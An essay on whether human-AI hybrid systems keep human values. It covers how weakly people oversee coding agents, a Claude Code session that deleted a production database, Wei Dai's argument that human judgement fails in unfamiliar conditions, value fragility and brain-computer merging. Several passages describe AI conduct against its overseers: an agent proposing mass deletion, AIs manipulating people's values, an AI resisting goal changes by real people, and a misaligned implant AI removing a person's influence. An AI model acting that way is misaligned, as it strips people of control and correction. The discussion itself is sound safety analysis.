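# Whether human-AI hybrid systems can keep human values

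## Human-AI hybrids and the grounds for trusting the human part

A human-AI hybrid is a system whose behaviour people and AI produce jointly. The people may only click "approve", or they may run a company in which software does much of the work. Many plans for safe AI rest on the assumption that a hybrid will keep to human values because it has people in it. Whether it does depends on how those people, the human part of the system, behave in positions that few people have held before.

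An everyday hybrid is a programmer working with a coding agent, an AI program that writes software and runs commands on the programmer's computer. One such agent is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, the agent shows the user a command before running it, and the user approves or refuses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence of whether users check them carefully. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a request was changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

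The exact rate deserves some caution, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the human check with an automated one. In another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions an agent proposed, depending on how the permission system worked. They did better than Anthropic's testers, but those rates are still poor for a safeguard. Indifference doesn't explain the approvals, since the Claude Code users who readily approve commands reject 39% of the agent's plans.

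### Forms of hybrid

The programmer who clicks through these requests is a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve or make each decision of a given kind. *Human oversight* is broader and covers any monitoring of an AI system by someone with the power to correct, stop or override it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user is usually also its overseer, so the person who wants the job finished is responsible for holding it up when necessary. A software update can change the user's role from approving to monitoring. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have started in a mode where an automated check reviews each command while the user watches. This doesn't necessarily reduce the user's control. *The 2026 Singapore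 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

One person can also direct many agents. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Amazon's coding product Kiro, told Doerrfeld (2026), in *One engineer, 50 agents*, that a single engineer on her team may have as many as 50 running at once, and that the engineer's work has shifted to planning and dividing up the task beforehand. But an adviser on the future of work told Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, that he or she has learnt to stop at two or three. Park (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, studied how 19 experienced developers supervise agents, then looked at public discussions among developers and found them handing part of the supervision to other agents,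 so the person may be reading one agent's report on another. In a controlled study with 16 participants, *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for supervising several agents, let developers finish more tasks with less effort, but some felt they knew the code less well afterwards.

The most extreme case so far is the run in which OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* reports that some ten thousand agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. People set the goals and redirected the work once, while the agents did nearly all the organizing.

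AI agents are already in wide use at 40% of companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, up from 27% a year earlier, according to McKinsey figures that Clark cites. In an institution staffed by both people and agents, the human part is many people, whose values may differ. Unlike a lone programmer, these people also have colleagues who can refuse, complain or leak. Each time an agent takes over a person's job, the institution probably loses a little of this capacity for resistance.

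The most closely integrated hybrids connect a brain directly to a machine. Implants already let some paralysed people move a cursor by thought. Proposals for *augmentation* go much further and would create a superhuman mind by enhancing one that already has human motives. Nobody has built such a mind, so evidence about it must come by analogy with other kinds of hybrid.

### Trust outside familiar conditions

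A machine-learning system learns from a set of examples called its training distribution. The rough counterpart for people is their *familiar conditions*, the situations in which their behaviour has formed and others have observed it. A *distribution shift* is a change from the situations in which a person or system developed or passed its tests to different ones, as when someone who learned to drive in a flat, dry town drives on an icy mountain road. *Out-of-distribution trust* means trusting an agent in conditions unlike those in which it earned the trust. A club does this if it has watched its treasurer handle a few hundred pounds a year honestly and then asks her to manage a fund of fifty million. She may well deserve the trust, but her record with small sums is weak evidence that she does.

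An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has built, or found by search, to make a system give a wrong answer. The standard case is a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice, which an image classifier then mislabels. An example made to fool one model often fools others, as *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes. Phishing emails are an everyday human equivalent. Fraudsters send out many versions and keep the wording that gets the most clicks, and wording that works on one recipient tends to work on thousands. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) uses "robustness" to mean resilience to adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events, and the term applies equally well to people.

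*Value corruption* is a change in a person's values, or in how the person applies them, that the person would reject on careful reflection. Suppose a salesman joins a firm intending to be honest, but after two years of earning commissions and hearing jokes about the customers, he sees misleading pensioners as part of the job. If he would be ashamed of this on careful reflection, his values have been corrupted. A man who gives up meat after reading about farms has also changed his values, but this is not value corruption if he stands by the change on reflection.

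With these terms the case against simply assuming that the human part is safe runs as follows.

1. People trust other people on the strength of their record.
2. That record comes mostly from familiar conditions, in which each person has limited power, circumstances change slowly, and other people are able to object.
3. Hybrid systems change those conditions.
4. Good behaviour in one set of conditions does not by itself show that the behaviour will continue in a different set.
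5. So the trust that people have earned does not transfer automatically to the human part of a hybrid system.

Wei Dai contributed the most to this argument. In a passage quoted on the wiki page *Human safety problem*, he wrote that a human is safe only in the sense of having passed "certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

Premise 1 is partly an empirical description of how trust works, and it looks incomplete. People also trust each other because they know from their own experience what motivates a person, such as affection or shame, and because a person in a strange situation can stop and think. Anyone who believes that these motives and this ability carry over to new conditions has a reason for trust beyond the record, and much of the disagreement is about how strong that reason is.

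Premise 2 is a historical claim with obvious exceptions. Absolute rulers had few limits on their power, and wars have overturned whole societies in weeks. What people did in those cases is also part of the record, and it hardly makes the record more reassuring. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad take humanity's moral history to suggest that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

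Premise 3 is also empirical, and whether it holds depends on the form of hybrid. Approving a command on one's own laptop gives a person little new power, though the pace of work is unfamiliar. Directing ten thousand agents gives one person a workforce that may never object.

Premise 4 is a rule of inference, so it leaves open how far good behaviour in fact carries over. Only evidence can settle that, and it may carry over quite well. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes this point about image models, which fall for adversarial examples that would not fool a person but may still be reliable enough for real use, even outside their training distribution. The same could be true of people. The conclusion is therefore only that fresh evidence about the human part is needed, not that the human part will fail. It also doesn't support leaving AI to itself, since AI systems have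 a far shorter record than people do.

An accident in February 2026 shows that a person's good record can fail to carry over to work with an AI agent. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online school, and teaches Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers using a file that lists what exists. As Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he was using Claude Code on a new laptop that lacked this file, so Terraform treated his servers as nonexistent and began creating duplicates. He stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and fetched the missing file from his old computer. He did not notice when the agent unpacked that file into the working folder, which meant the list now described the live platform. The agent then proposed destroying everything on the list at once, and he let it run because that seemed logical to him. This deleted two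 and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later.

In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said that by hand he would never have unpacked that file and then run that command, because he knows exactly what the combination does. His competence was real, but he had acquired it by doing each step himself. With the agent, he followed the steps indirectly, late in the evening, with no colleague on the project to ask a question. The machine part was not always the weaker one. The agent had advised him to keep his two projects separate, and he overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. We can't tell from one accident how often this happens, but it shows how the conditions under which a person built a good record can change without him feeling any less sure of himself.

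### How the human part can fail

Grigorev meant well but missed something. Meaning harm and having no say in the matter are different failures, and evidence for one of the three is not evidence for the others.

A person in a hybrid system may use the machine for ends that others have good reason to reject. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. The oversight fails only because of the overseer's intentions. Value corruption can lead to the same problem, since a person whose values have become corrupt may sincerely pursue bad ends.

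The person may also judge poorly or fail to notice problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants were busy running tests and inspecting outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not people tended to find the defect in a given task. Sometimes the person lacks the necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, attributes 31 of them to approval requests that showed a command without showing what it would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

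Finally, the person may behave and judge well but no longer determine the outcome. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure that ignores the human's input by default. The person can also lose control because the chance to override lasts only a fraction of a second, or because the material is too hard to understand. The Navier-Stokes proof fills 166 pages, and in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians who believe it is correct said they could extract very little understanding from it. That is mostly a disappointment in mathematics, but if the proof were a plan for a power grid, competent and well-meaning officials could sign it without shaping anything in it.

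These failures correspond fairly well to the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary and sufficient for effective oversight. Bad behaviour is a lack of *fitting intentions*. Failing to notice problems is a lack of *epistemic access* (sufficient knowledge of the situation) or of *self-control* (which includes the ability to keep paying attention). Losing control of the outcome is a lack of *causal power*. On their account, a person without knowledge, self-control or causal power is not morally responsible for the result, so an institution can keep someone in the loop to take the blame for decisions they didn't really make. The failures also need different remedies, since choosing more honest people doesn't make a bored reviewer attentive, and neither honesty nor attention fixes a stop button that doesn't work.

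### What "human values" means

Whether a hybrid keeps human values also depends on what "human values" means. It can mean what people do, what they say they want, or what they would endorse on reflection, and these differed in Grigorev's case. Judged by his actions, he valued speed and saving a few dollars a month over a margin of safety. Yet he had told the agent that this was the production system and that it must not touch it. After reflection, he built backups that do not depend on the database, and he now runs every destructive command himself. He still thinks agents are worth using, and he kept both projects in one cloud account because fully separating them seemed too much trouble for one person.

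Defining human values as whatever people do makes it too easy for a hybrid to keep them, since it does so almost by definition for as long as the human part decides anything. A careless approval would count as an expression of the person's values, and so would the corrupted salesman's new habits. Only a loss of control over the outcome would count as failure. A system that learns from clicks and approvals in effect uses this definition.

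If human values are what people say they want, one can detect when people have failed to notice something by comparing the instruction with the result. But people give instructions without foreseeing the cases they will apply to, and the more unfamiliar the conditions, the less guidance those instructions give.

The most demanding sense of "human values" is what people would endorse on reflection, and it is the only sense in which values can be corrupted. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe the conclusions of reflection that hasn't happened, and two thoughtful people may reach different ones. Dale and Saad add that natural selection shaped at least some human values, and that this origin undermines them according to some arguments, so it is far from obvious what an AI should align with instead of present preferences. A hybrid system could therefore imitate its users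 and follow their instructions but still fail by the standard they would choose on reflection.

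## The theoretical argument that good human behaviour may not carry over to new conditions

In December 2018 Wei Dai published two short posts asking AI safety researchers to stop assuming that people are the safe part of a system. A common plan was to start with a team of trusted people, add an AI they had trained, and argue step by step that each more powerful version would be as safe as the one before. Dai objected to the assumption that the original team was safe. He sees the human mind as partly a collection of learning modules that evolved with little foresight, so he expects it to share the faults of machine-learning systems, such as vulnerability to adversarial examples and bad behaviour after a distribution shift.

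Dai said that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, surrounded by a lot of bad behaviour. This is a stronger claim than the widely accepted view that human judgement has some bugs that show up in rare cases. A designer can list rare bugs and work around them, but if the safe region is small, almost any large change in circumstances is dangerous.

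### How a helpful AI could corrupt values

An AI could do this damage while sincerely trying to help. It might give people power so fast that their moral development falls behind, or offer pleasures that some part of their motivation can't resist, as video games and social media already do in a weaker form. It might answer a moral question with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Even finding out what a user wants is risky, because an AI that tries many options and keeps whichever gets the strongest reaction is doing roughly what an attacker does to find an adversarial example.

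Dai accepts that people would invent new addictions even without AI, but he worries that AI speeds up technology more than it speeds up the understanding of how to handle technology safely. His example is a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an obedient AI that is brilliant at designing them but only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone might prefer that nobody build such weapons, yet once several countries have the AI, they will probably build them sooner than they would have without it.

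People can also use their AIs to change other people's values deliberately, and Dai thinks attackers have the advantage. Training an AI to manipulate people is straightforward because success is easy to measure, by whether the target has accepted the new values or started to act in the manipulator's favour. A defending AI has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that distinction. Blocking all outside contact would work, but it would sacrifice the person's moral growth. Dai also expects people with simple, fixed values to have an advantage. They can tell their AIs to block any message that might change their minds, whereas people who are unsure what is right need to keep listening.

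The first of these advantages is smaller than it looks. A manipulator can quickly check only whether a person agrees today, and agreement often fades. A defender can also measure some things, such as whether a message contains false statements or whether the person still agrees after learning how the sender chose it. These tests would still miss a selection of true statements that misleads as a whole.

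### Cases that nobody's intuitions were formed on

Dai used a thought experiment to show how quickly people reach questions that moral instinct can't settle. Imagine that you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May you shut the game down? Does it help to save its state first, and does it matter whether you ever mean to resume it? If you can't save the game, is it enough that you could recreate the creatures from a random seed, even if you have no plans to do so? Does it make a difference if the same creatures are living in other copies of the game across the galaxy, or in a second copy on the same machine? Do you owe them relief from suffering, or happier lives than they would naturally have?

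Leaving the game running is not a safe default, because if shutting it down is permissible, keeping it on wastes resources that could create more value elsewhere.

The questions are good evidence that instinct gives little guidance in such a case, but weaker evidence that people would behave badly in it, because most readers notice that they don't know the answer. An image classifier that mistakes a gorilla for a school bus often does so with high confidence, while a confused person can wait and ask someone. Dai agrees that confusion works as a warning, but points out that the safe action is unclear when people are confused about their own values, and some decisions can't wait.

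One commenter raised the more basic question of what a person's values could be wrong about if they are themselves the standard. An image classifier, by contrast, is wrong when it disagrees with the facts or with human judgement. Dai replied that values probably apply to a person's mental model of a situation rather than directly to physical reality. If a situation is too strange, the model breaks down and the resulting preference is close to random. He saw no reason to treat that preference as what the person really values. He suggested that many ineffective charities already exploit something similar, by triggering the part of the mind that estimates how much good a donation does. This reply relies on the most demanding sense of "human values", what people would endorse on reflection, so someone who defines human values as whatever people choose can't accept it.

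### Reasoning and instinct as safeguards

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick value judgements to be horribly wrong outside present-day environments, but he wasn't convinced that the same held for explicit reasoning, which lets people notice that a case is unusual. Explicit reasoning has worked well in settings far from those in which humans evolved, whereas adversarial examples make image models fail on inputs very close to their training data.

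Dai answered that reasoning may eventually reach the right conclusion but can be wrong for a long time, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people reason well enough to get there. He said that instinct and reasoning do check each other, but that motivated thinking can push both in the same direction, and that sometimes one is so confident that it overrides the other. He gave Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as examples of people already exploiting these weaknesses in others. Shah agreed on balance that very persuasive but wrong arguments are probably reasoning's equivalent of adversarial examples, though he still thought reasoning's record made the case less obvious.

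Reasoning has mostly succeeded at finding out facts and getting things done. When an engineer has a false belief about steel, the bridge falls down and reveals the error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that a mind with the wrong goals gets no comparable correction from reality. If he is right, the success of science over four centuries is little evidence about whether reasoning keeps people's values from going wrong.

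There is better evidence that at least one human motive survives a change of conditions. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that people pursue prestige through decades-long careers completely foreign to the environment in which the drive evolved. This counts against the idea that human motives turn random as soon as circumstances change. It offers little reassurance about human values, though. Dai considers morality itself to be largely a status game, and a drive for status will support whatever values the local group rewards, even if the drive carries over perfectly.

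The commenter cousin_it reversed Shah's view, arguing that reflection leads people astray and instinct keeps them safe. A person may reason his way to a theory that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, and be held back by a gut feeling that so much killing is wrong. Dai first replied that gut feelings come from narrow experience, which was the point of the game example, and then settled on the view that instinct and reflection should check each other. That seems right, but it implies that people are least protected where neither gives clear guidance. The game is such a case because, unlike in the massacre example, instinct gives no answer, and reasoning gives too many.

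Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, accepted most of Dai's premises, including that some inputs make people behave badly and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone. But he doubted that calling these "machine-learning problems in humans" added anything, because the remedies for humans and models are so different. A developer can retrain a model on the examples that fooled it, or train a second model to detect them, but nobody can do the equivalent to a population. The remedies Christiano listed included research into what corrupts values, AIs that are better at helping people work out what they want, safer default settings in potentially manipulative products, and more influence for people who have shown wisdom.

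He also distinguished an AI's trainers from its users. A company can select and coach its trainers, but it can't choose wiser users. Shah had hoped that highly trained supervisors could teach AIs to consider whether humanity was ready for a given technology. Dai saw a new risk in this, because a small group with so much influence might become corrupt. Christiano said he still disagreed mildly with Dai about how important and tractable the various problems are. The exchange left open how large the safe region is, which an analogy can't settle.

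### Learning from idealized humans

If real people are unreliable in strange conditions, an AI could perhaps take its values from people who never face such conditions. Dai proposed giving ultimate control to *idealized humans*, such as detailed computer emulations of human minds living with companions in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, out of reach of anyone who might manipulate them. The AI's final goal would be defined in terms of the views these people would reach after long reflection. Nobody can run such a simulation, so the AI would start by learning from real people, as the best available evidence of what the idealized ones would conclude. If the real people later became corrupt, a sufficiently powerful AI could stop relying on them and work out those conclusions directly.

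Shah's main objection was that sheltered people may judge badly because they are sheltered. He cited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding acceptable but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. Real circumstances would also be a distribution shift for the idealized humans. The reply was that they could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement, but at their own pace and only when ready. Shah then withdrew the objection.

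Idealized humans might also conclude that they are living in a simulation and change their behaviour, or they might favour themselves over the real people they stand in for. If anything unusual got through to them, they would have all the ordinary human weaknesses. An inaccurate emulation would make worse decisions than the original.

The biggest problem with idealizing the humans is that it weakens human oversight. Dai said the AI should resist any attempt by real people to change its final goal, since they might be corrupt in a way it can't yet detect. But an AI with a mistaken idea of the idealized humans would resist in the same way. Idealization helps define uncorrupted values, but using it as a safeguard means trusting the AI's theory of people instead of the human part of the system.

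### Whether mistaken values correct themselves

A less drastic hope is that a hybrid system with slightly wrong values will gradually improve them. Christiano had made an argument of this kind for *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that accepts correction from its overseer. Even if such an AI knows its overseer's preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer wants it to understand them better, so it moves towards them. He called this a broad *basin of attraction* around corrigibility, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. An AI that starts close enough to corrigible doesn't need to share its overseer's values exactly.

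Dai's later post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a follow-up to *Morality is Scary*, applies the same reasoning to the overseer. An overseer and a corrigible AI together form a system that may hold a distorted version of the overseer's true values. The overseer may give too much weight to a current ideology, or innocently misjudge which new experiences are safe. The worst distortions are in preferences about one's own future preferences, such as having no interest in arguments against one's beliefs or choosing advisers who always agree, because these prevent a person from correcting the other distortions. For the whole system to end up with good values, there would have to be a broad basin of attraction around the overseer's true values as well as around corrigibility. If the basin around the overseer's values exists, other ways of building AI could rely on it too, so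 it would not be a special advantage of corrigible AI.

In the replies, one commenter guessed that the basin is thick in some directions and thin in others, and that people would stay inside it if they were careful enough. Dai doubted that they would be. He estimated that at most three people were working full time on how AI should handle questions about reflection and about preferences over preferences. Another commenter described how a system might drift even if everyone is careful. The AI shapes a society, the people who grow up in it correct the AI, and this continues for generations. People could approve of each step at the time and still end up somewhere that people today would rightly reject. Dai has since written in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, at least one AI risk that doesn't involve an AI takeover probably can't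 be reduced to an acceptable level.

### Value fragility

A related argument holds that even a small error in values can be disastrous once someone pursues those values hard enough. Yudkowsky made the classic case in *Value is Fragile* (2009). A mind with almost every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about, might fill the future with the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, while nobody discovered anything or helped anyone. A mind with every value except a concern for conscious experience might make real discoveries that no one was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky claims that several such omissions, though not all, would each be enough to make the future worthless.

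These errors are special because each removes a whole component of value. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, compared this argument to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Such a face does look wrong, but machine-learning systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose.

Adding something to human values may do less harm than leaving something out. *On the fragility of values* argues that an agent maximizing the sum of the right values and some other goal would still produce a good world, given an assumption about how the two are scaled. On this view, values are fairly robust once fully specified, and specifying them is the fragile step. The scaling matters because if each unit of resources always adds more to the other goal than to the right values, the agent will spend everything on the other goal. The result is safer if the other goal has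 diminishing returns, because the next unit will eventually add more to the right values.

The more general argument for fragility relies on *extremal Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it, as when a school judged on test results teaches only the test. In the extremal form, two measures give similar results for ordinary options but different results for the extreme options that strong optimization selects. The blogger Scott Alexander applied this to moral systems. Nearly all of them agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, because people built them to fit the same everyday cases. Taken to extremes, he wrote, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality recommends singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compared them to train lines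 that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite sides of the map.

Alexander's systems are all human, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from this point in *An even deeper atheism*, asking why extremal Goodhart would be a problem for AIs but not for people. The usual argument is that AIs have inconsistent drives, that they will reconcile these drives in unpredictable ways, and that the resulting goals will be slightly off and therefore disastrous when pursued to the limit. Human drives are also inconsistent. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept an endlessly repeated blissful experience, or a life inside a machine that simulates happiness, futures Yudkowsky regards as worthless. Two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure might each consider the other's ideal universe a waste. Egoists disagree even more plainly, since each wants things for himself.

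People do share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, and perhaps they would agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith replies that this is a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If one refuses such hypotheses altogether, the argument also implies that a person can't trust her own future self, because a book or a bout of indigestion might change her values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He uses it to show how far the abstract argument extends when nothing is known about how much values differ in practice.

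### A worked example

To illustrate the argument with simple numbers, suppose Ruth and Tom each score the same set of options. Each person's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between their scores is 0.9. Ruth picks the option she scores highest, and Tom has to accept it.

Ruth's favourite out of 1,000 options scores about 3.2 for her on average. Tom's expected score for the same option is 0.9 times that, or about 2.9. If she chooses from a million options, the figures are about 4.9 and 4.4. As the list grows, they become less likely to have the same favourite, so in that sense their values diverge. But Tom also does better on average when Ruth chooses from the longer list, so in this example strong optimization of slightly different values harms neither of them.

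Now suppose that only 1,000 of the million options are familiar, and outside them the two sets of scores are unrelated. Ruth's favourite is almost certain to be an unfamiliar option. It still scores about 4.9 for her, but Tom's expected score drops to the average, 0. Searching all million options instead of only the familiar ones therefore raises Ruth's score by 1.7 points and lowers Tom's expected score by 2.9.

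The wider search leaves Tom worse off if the correlation among unfamiliar options is below about 0.6, and better off if it is above that, since 0.6 times 4.9 is about the 2.9 he had before. So the argument from extremal Goodhart works only if agreement is substantially weaker outside familiar conditions, and neither strong optimization nor a small difference in values is enough to weaken it that much.

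Disaster is also possible without a sharp border between familiar and unfamiliar options. Suppose that Ruth's score is Tom's score plus a difference in taste that is independent of his score. An option can then get an extremely high score from Ruth because Tom loves it too or because the difference is huge. If the difference also follows a bell curve, both contribute, and the result is the harmless first case. If the difference is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, it accounts for almost all of Ruth's score once that score is high enough. Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump. When a sum of independent heavy-tailed quantities is extremely large, one of them has usually supplied nearly all of it. Here, the difference does so because it is the only part with a heavy tail.

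Suppose the difference follows a standard heavy-tailed curve (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), scaled so that the overall correlation between Ruth's and Tom's scores is still 0.9. A difference above 10 then occurs about once in 41,000 options, whereas Tom would practically never give a score that high. Ruth's favourite out of a million options is typically about 30 standard deviations above her average, but Tom's expected score for it is about 0.1.

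| Relation between the two sets of scores | Options searched | Ruth's score for her favourite | Tom's expected score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.9 throughout | 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Correlation 0.9 throughout | 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 for 1,000 familiar options, 0 for the rest | 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 overall, with a heavy-tailed difference | 1,000,000 | about 30 | 0.1 |

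Ruth and Tom could easily miss the problem if they only compared their views on ordinary choices. In a list of twenty options, there is only about a 5% chance that any has a difference above 2. So a high correlation in everyday life is compatible with both the harmless case and the disastrous one.

Which case fits people depends on how they value extreme outcomes. Someone who thinks a universe with twice as many happy minds is always twice as good can give enormous scores to futures that most people care little about. If her neighbour's wants level off once his family and town are flourishing, the difference between their scores will have a very long tail. If her wants level off too, neither can score any future high enough for the difference to become extreme. Carlsmith mentions that selfish wants may saturate in this way, but notes that this is another convenient hypothesis, and that if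 saturation helps with people, one could try to give AIs values that saturate as well.

How bad the outcome is also depends on what "average" means. An average plan for a town park would still produce a park, but Yudkowsky has in mind a random arrangement of matter, which contains nothing that anyone cares about.

The same arithmetic applies to Dai's worry if we replace Tom with Ruth herself after careful reflection, so that the two sets of scores are her immediate reactions and her considered judgements. When she chooses among a handful of plans that colleagues have written, the gap between the two probably does little harm. But if an AI generates a million plans and shows her the one she will like most, its search will also find the plans her reactions are most mistaken about. Agreement among people doesn't protect against this, because people who share the same weakness will all approve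 the same bad plan.

### Carlsmith's reservations

Carlsmith doesn't think most people would be disastrous by one another's standards. He expects that a great many people, even with unlimited power, would produce a future far better than a worthless one. He says the argument from extremal Goodhart is far from conclusive, and that its supporters need to explain much better when and why the correlation breaks down. In later notes he separated two claims. The first is that slightly different people would reach different values after reflection, which he thinks is probably false for at least small variations on a single person. The second is that slightly different values lead to very different futures under extreme optimization, which he finds plausible for some values and false for others.

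Carlsmith returned to the subject in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He accepts that if an agent's long-term goals are not exactly right, pursuing them with extreme force leads to a future with roughly no value, but argues that much decent behaviour doesn't come from pursuing long-term goals. An honest person mostly just refuses to lie, without trying to bring about the world with the fewest lies. Carlsmith imagines a second agent with a slightly different concept, "schmonesty", which rules out nearly the same actions. The small difference matters less here because neither agent is searching for the most honest action imaginable.

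This may be the best reason to expect human decency to carry over, but it has a known weakness. An agent that wants a result badly enough will look for a way to get it that its scruples don't quite forbid. People do this too, but they have limited time and imagination, and an AI working for them could find many more such ways.

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* gives a more biological explanation of why people don't always behave like ruthless maximizers. It proposes that the human brain has a built-in "Approval Reward" which plays a large part in social life, morality and self-image. If so, people differ in an important way from the AIs in the theoretical argument. But this safeguard may depend on who gives the approval, and someone surrounded by flattering machines might receive the reward without having to behave well.

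Carlsmith suggests more broadly that much of the problem concerns the balance of power. People have never shared one set of values, and they live together in part because laws, rivals and the need for cooperation stop any of them from imposing their own. A commenter on his essay similarly doubted that adding powerful strangers with different values is always bad for a person. If it were, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone, and each person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The commenter found that hard to believe because strangers also trade, invent and mostly obey the law.

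Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from this. AI may upset the balance of power, and a world with many competing AIs is no safer for people if none of the AIs cares about them. The balance is also one of the familiar conditions behind people's record of good behaviour, and very few people have ever been able to impose their values on everyone else.

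## What happens to the human part as the machine part grows

People could try to preserve the balance of power by becoming more capable along with their machines. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for doing this. Some would wire computers into the brain. Others rely on *mind uploading*, which means copying the information in a brain onto a computer so that the mind runs there. Claims about the values of such minds are still predictions.

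### Merged minds

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis doubted that merging would leave much of the person. He thought a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of the joint mind would be insignificant, and the result would hardly differ from a pure AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers, partly agreed. He expected such connections to help people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

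The human part could still keep much of the control while doing only a small share of the processing. The hypothalamus weighs about four grams, roughly 0.3% of the brain, yet it does much to govern hunger, sleep and body temperature. A brain might similarly direct an enormous machine, as long as the machine has no conflicting goals. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, hopes for something like this. He describes AI as a further layer of the mind that would feel as much a part of the person as the cortex and the limbic system (older structures involved in emotion) do now.

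niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, objects that the limbic system is not a more intelligent agent than the cortex with different goals, whereas a misaligned AI would be. Such an AI would have a reason to remove the person's influence, because the person might interfere with its plans. If the implant could send signals into the brain as well as read them, the AI would also have a direct means of doing so. Merging therefore seems safe only with an AI that is already aligned.

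niplav also suspects that "merging" is mostly a name for faster interaction. A person with a keyboard can already do nearly everything that a person with an implant could do to supervise an AI, only more slowly. If an implant makes the supervisor twice as fast, she loses the advantage as soon as the AI becomes twice as fast too.

Even a well-behaved machine might change the person attached to it. Kevin Warwick, an engineer who had electrodes implanted in his own arm, suggested that people joined to machines could develop "cyborg values" different from ordinary human ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that this depends on the design. A person could stay roughly human and keep her original values if her prosthetic extension works on the same principles as the brain and integrates with it gradually, but she might not if she attaches very alien software.

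That is a fair reply to de Garis, who treats all machine parts alike, but nobody knows how similar the extension would have to be. Although gradual integration gives the old part of the mind time to shape the new part, it also makes a change of values harder to notice, as with the salesman who took two years to become dishonest.

### Competition among uploaded minds

Competition could change the values of a population of uploads even if no individual wanted to change. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined uploads who buy skills from specialist modules instead of maintaining their own. They might start with arithmetic, then add a module that puts their thoughts into words, and finally one that scans their goals and makes their personal decisions. Uploads who preferred to do these things themselves would lose ground to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich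 and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the minds stay conscious, but friendship, humour and art die out because non-stop drudgery is more productive.

The economist Robin Hanson expected employers to copy uploads who work well and don't object to being copied. Most of the population would then be comfortable with being copied, and with being deleted as long as another copy survives. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, thought there might also be strong pressure towards copies that willingly sacrifice themselves for the rest of the group.

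To see how fast this could happen, suppose that 10 uploads out of 1,000 agree to copying and the other 990 refuse. If the willing ones double in number every month, there will be 10,240 of them after ten months, or 91% of the population. Nobody has changed their mind, and the 990 still have all the values they started with. (Bostrom thought that uploads might double in days or less.)

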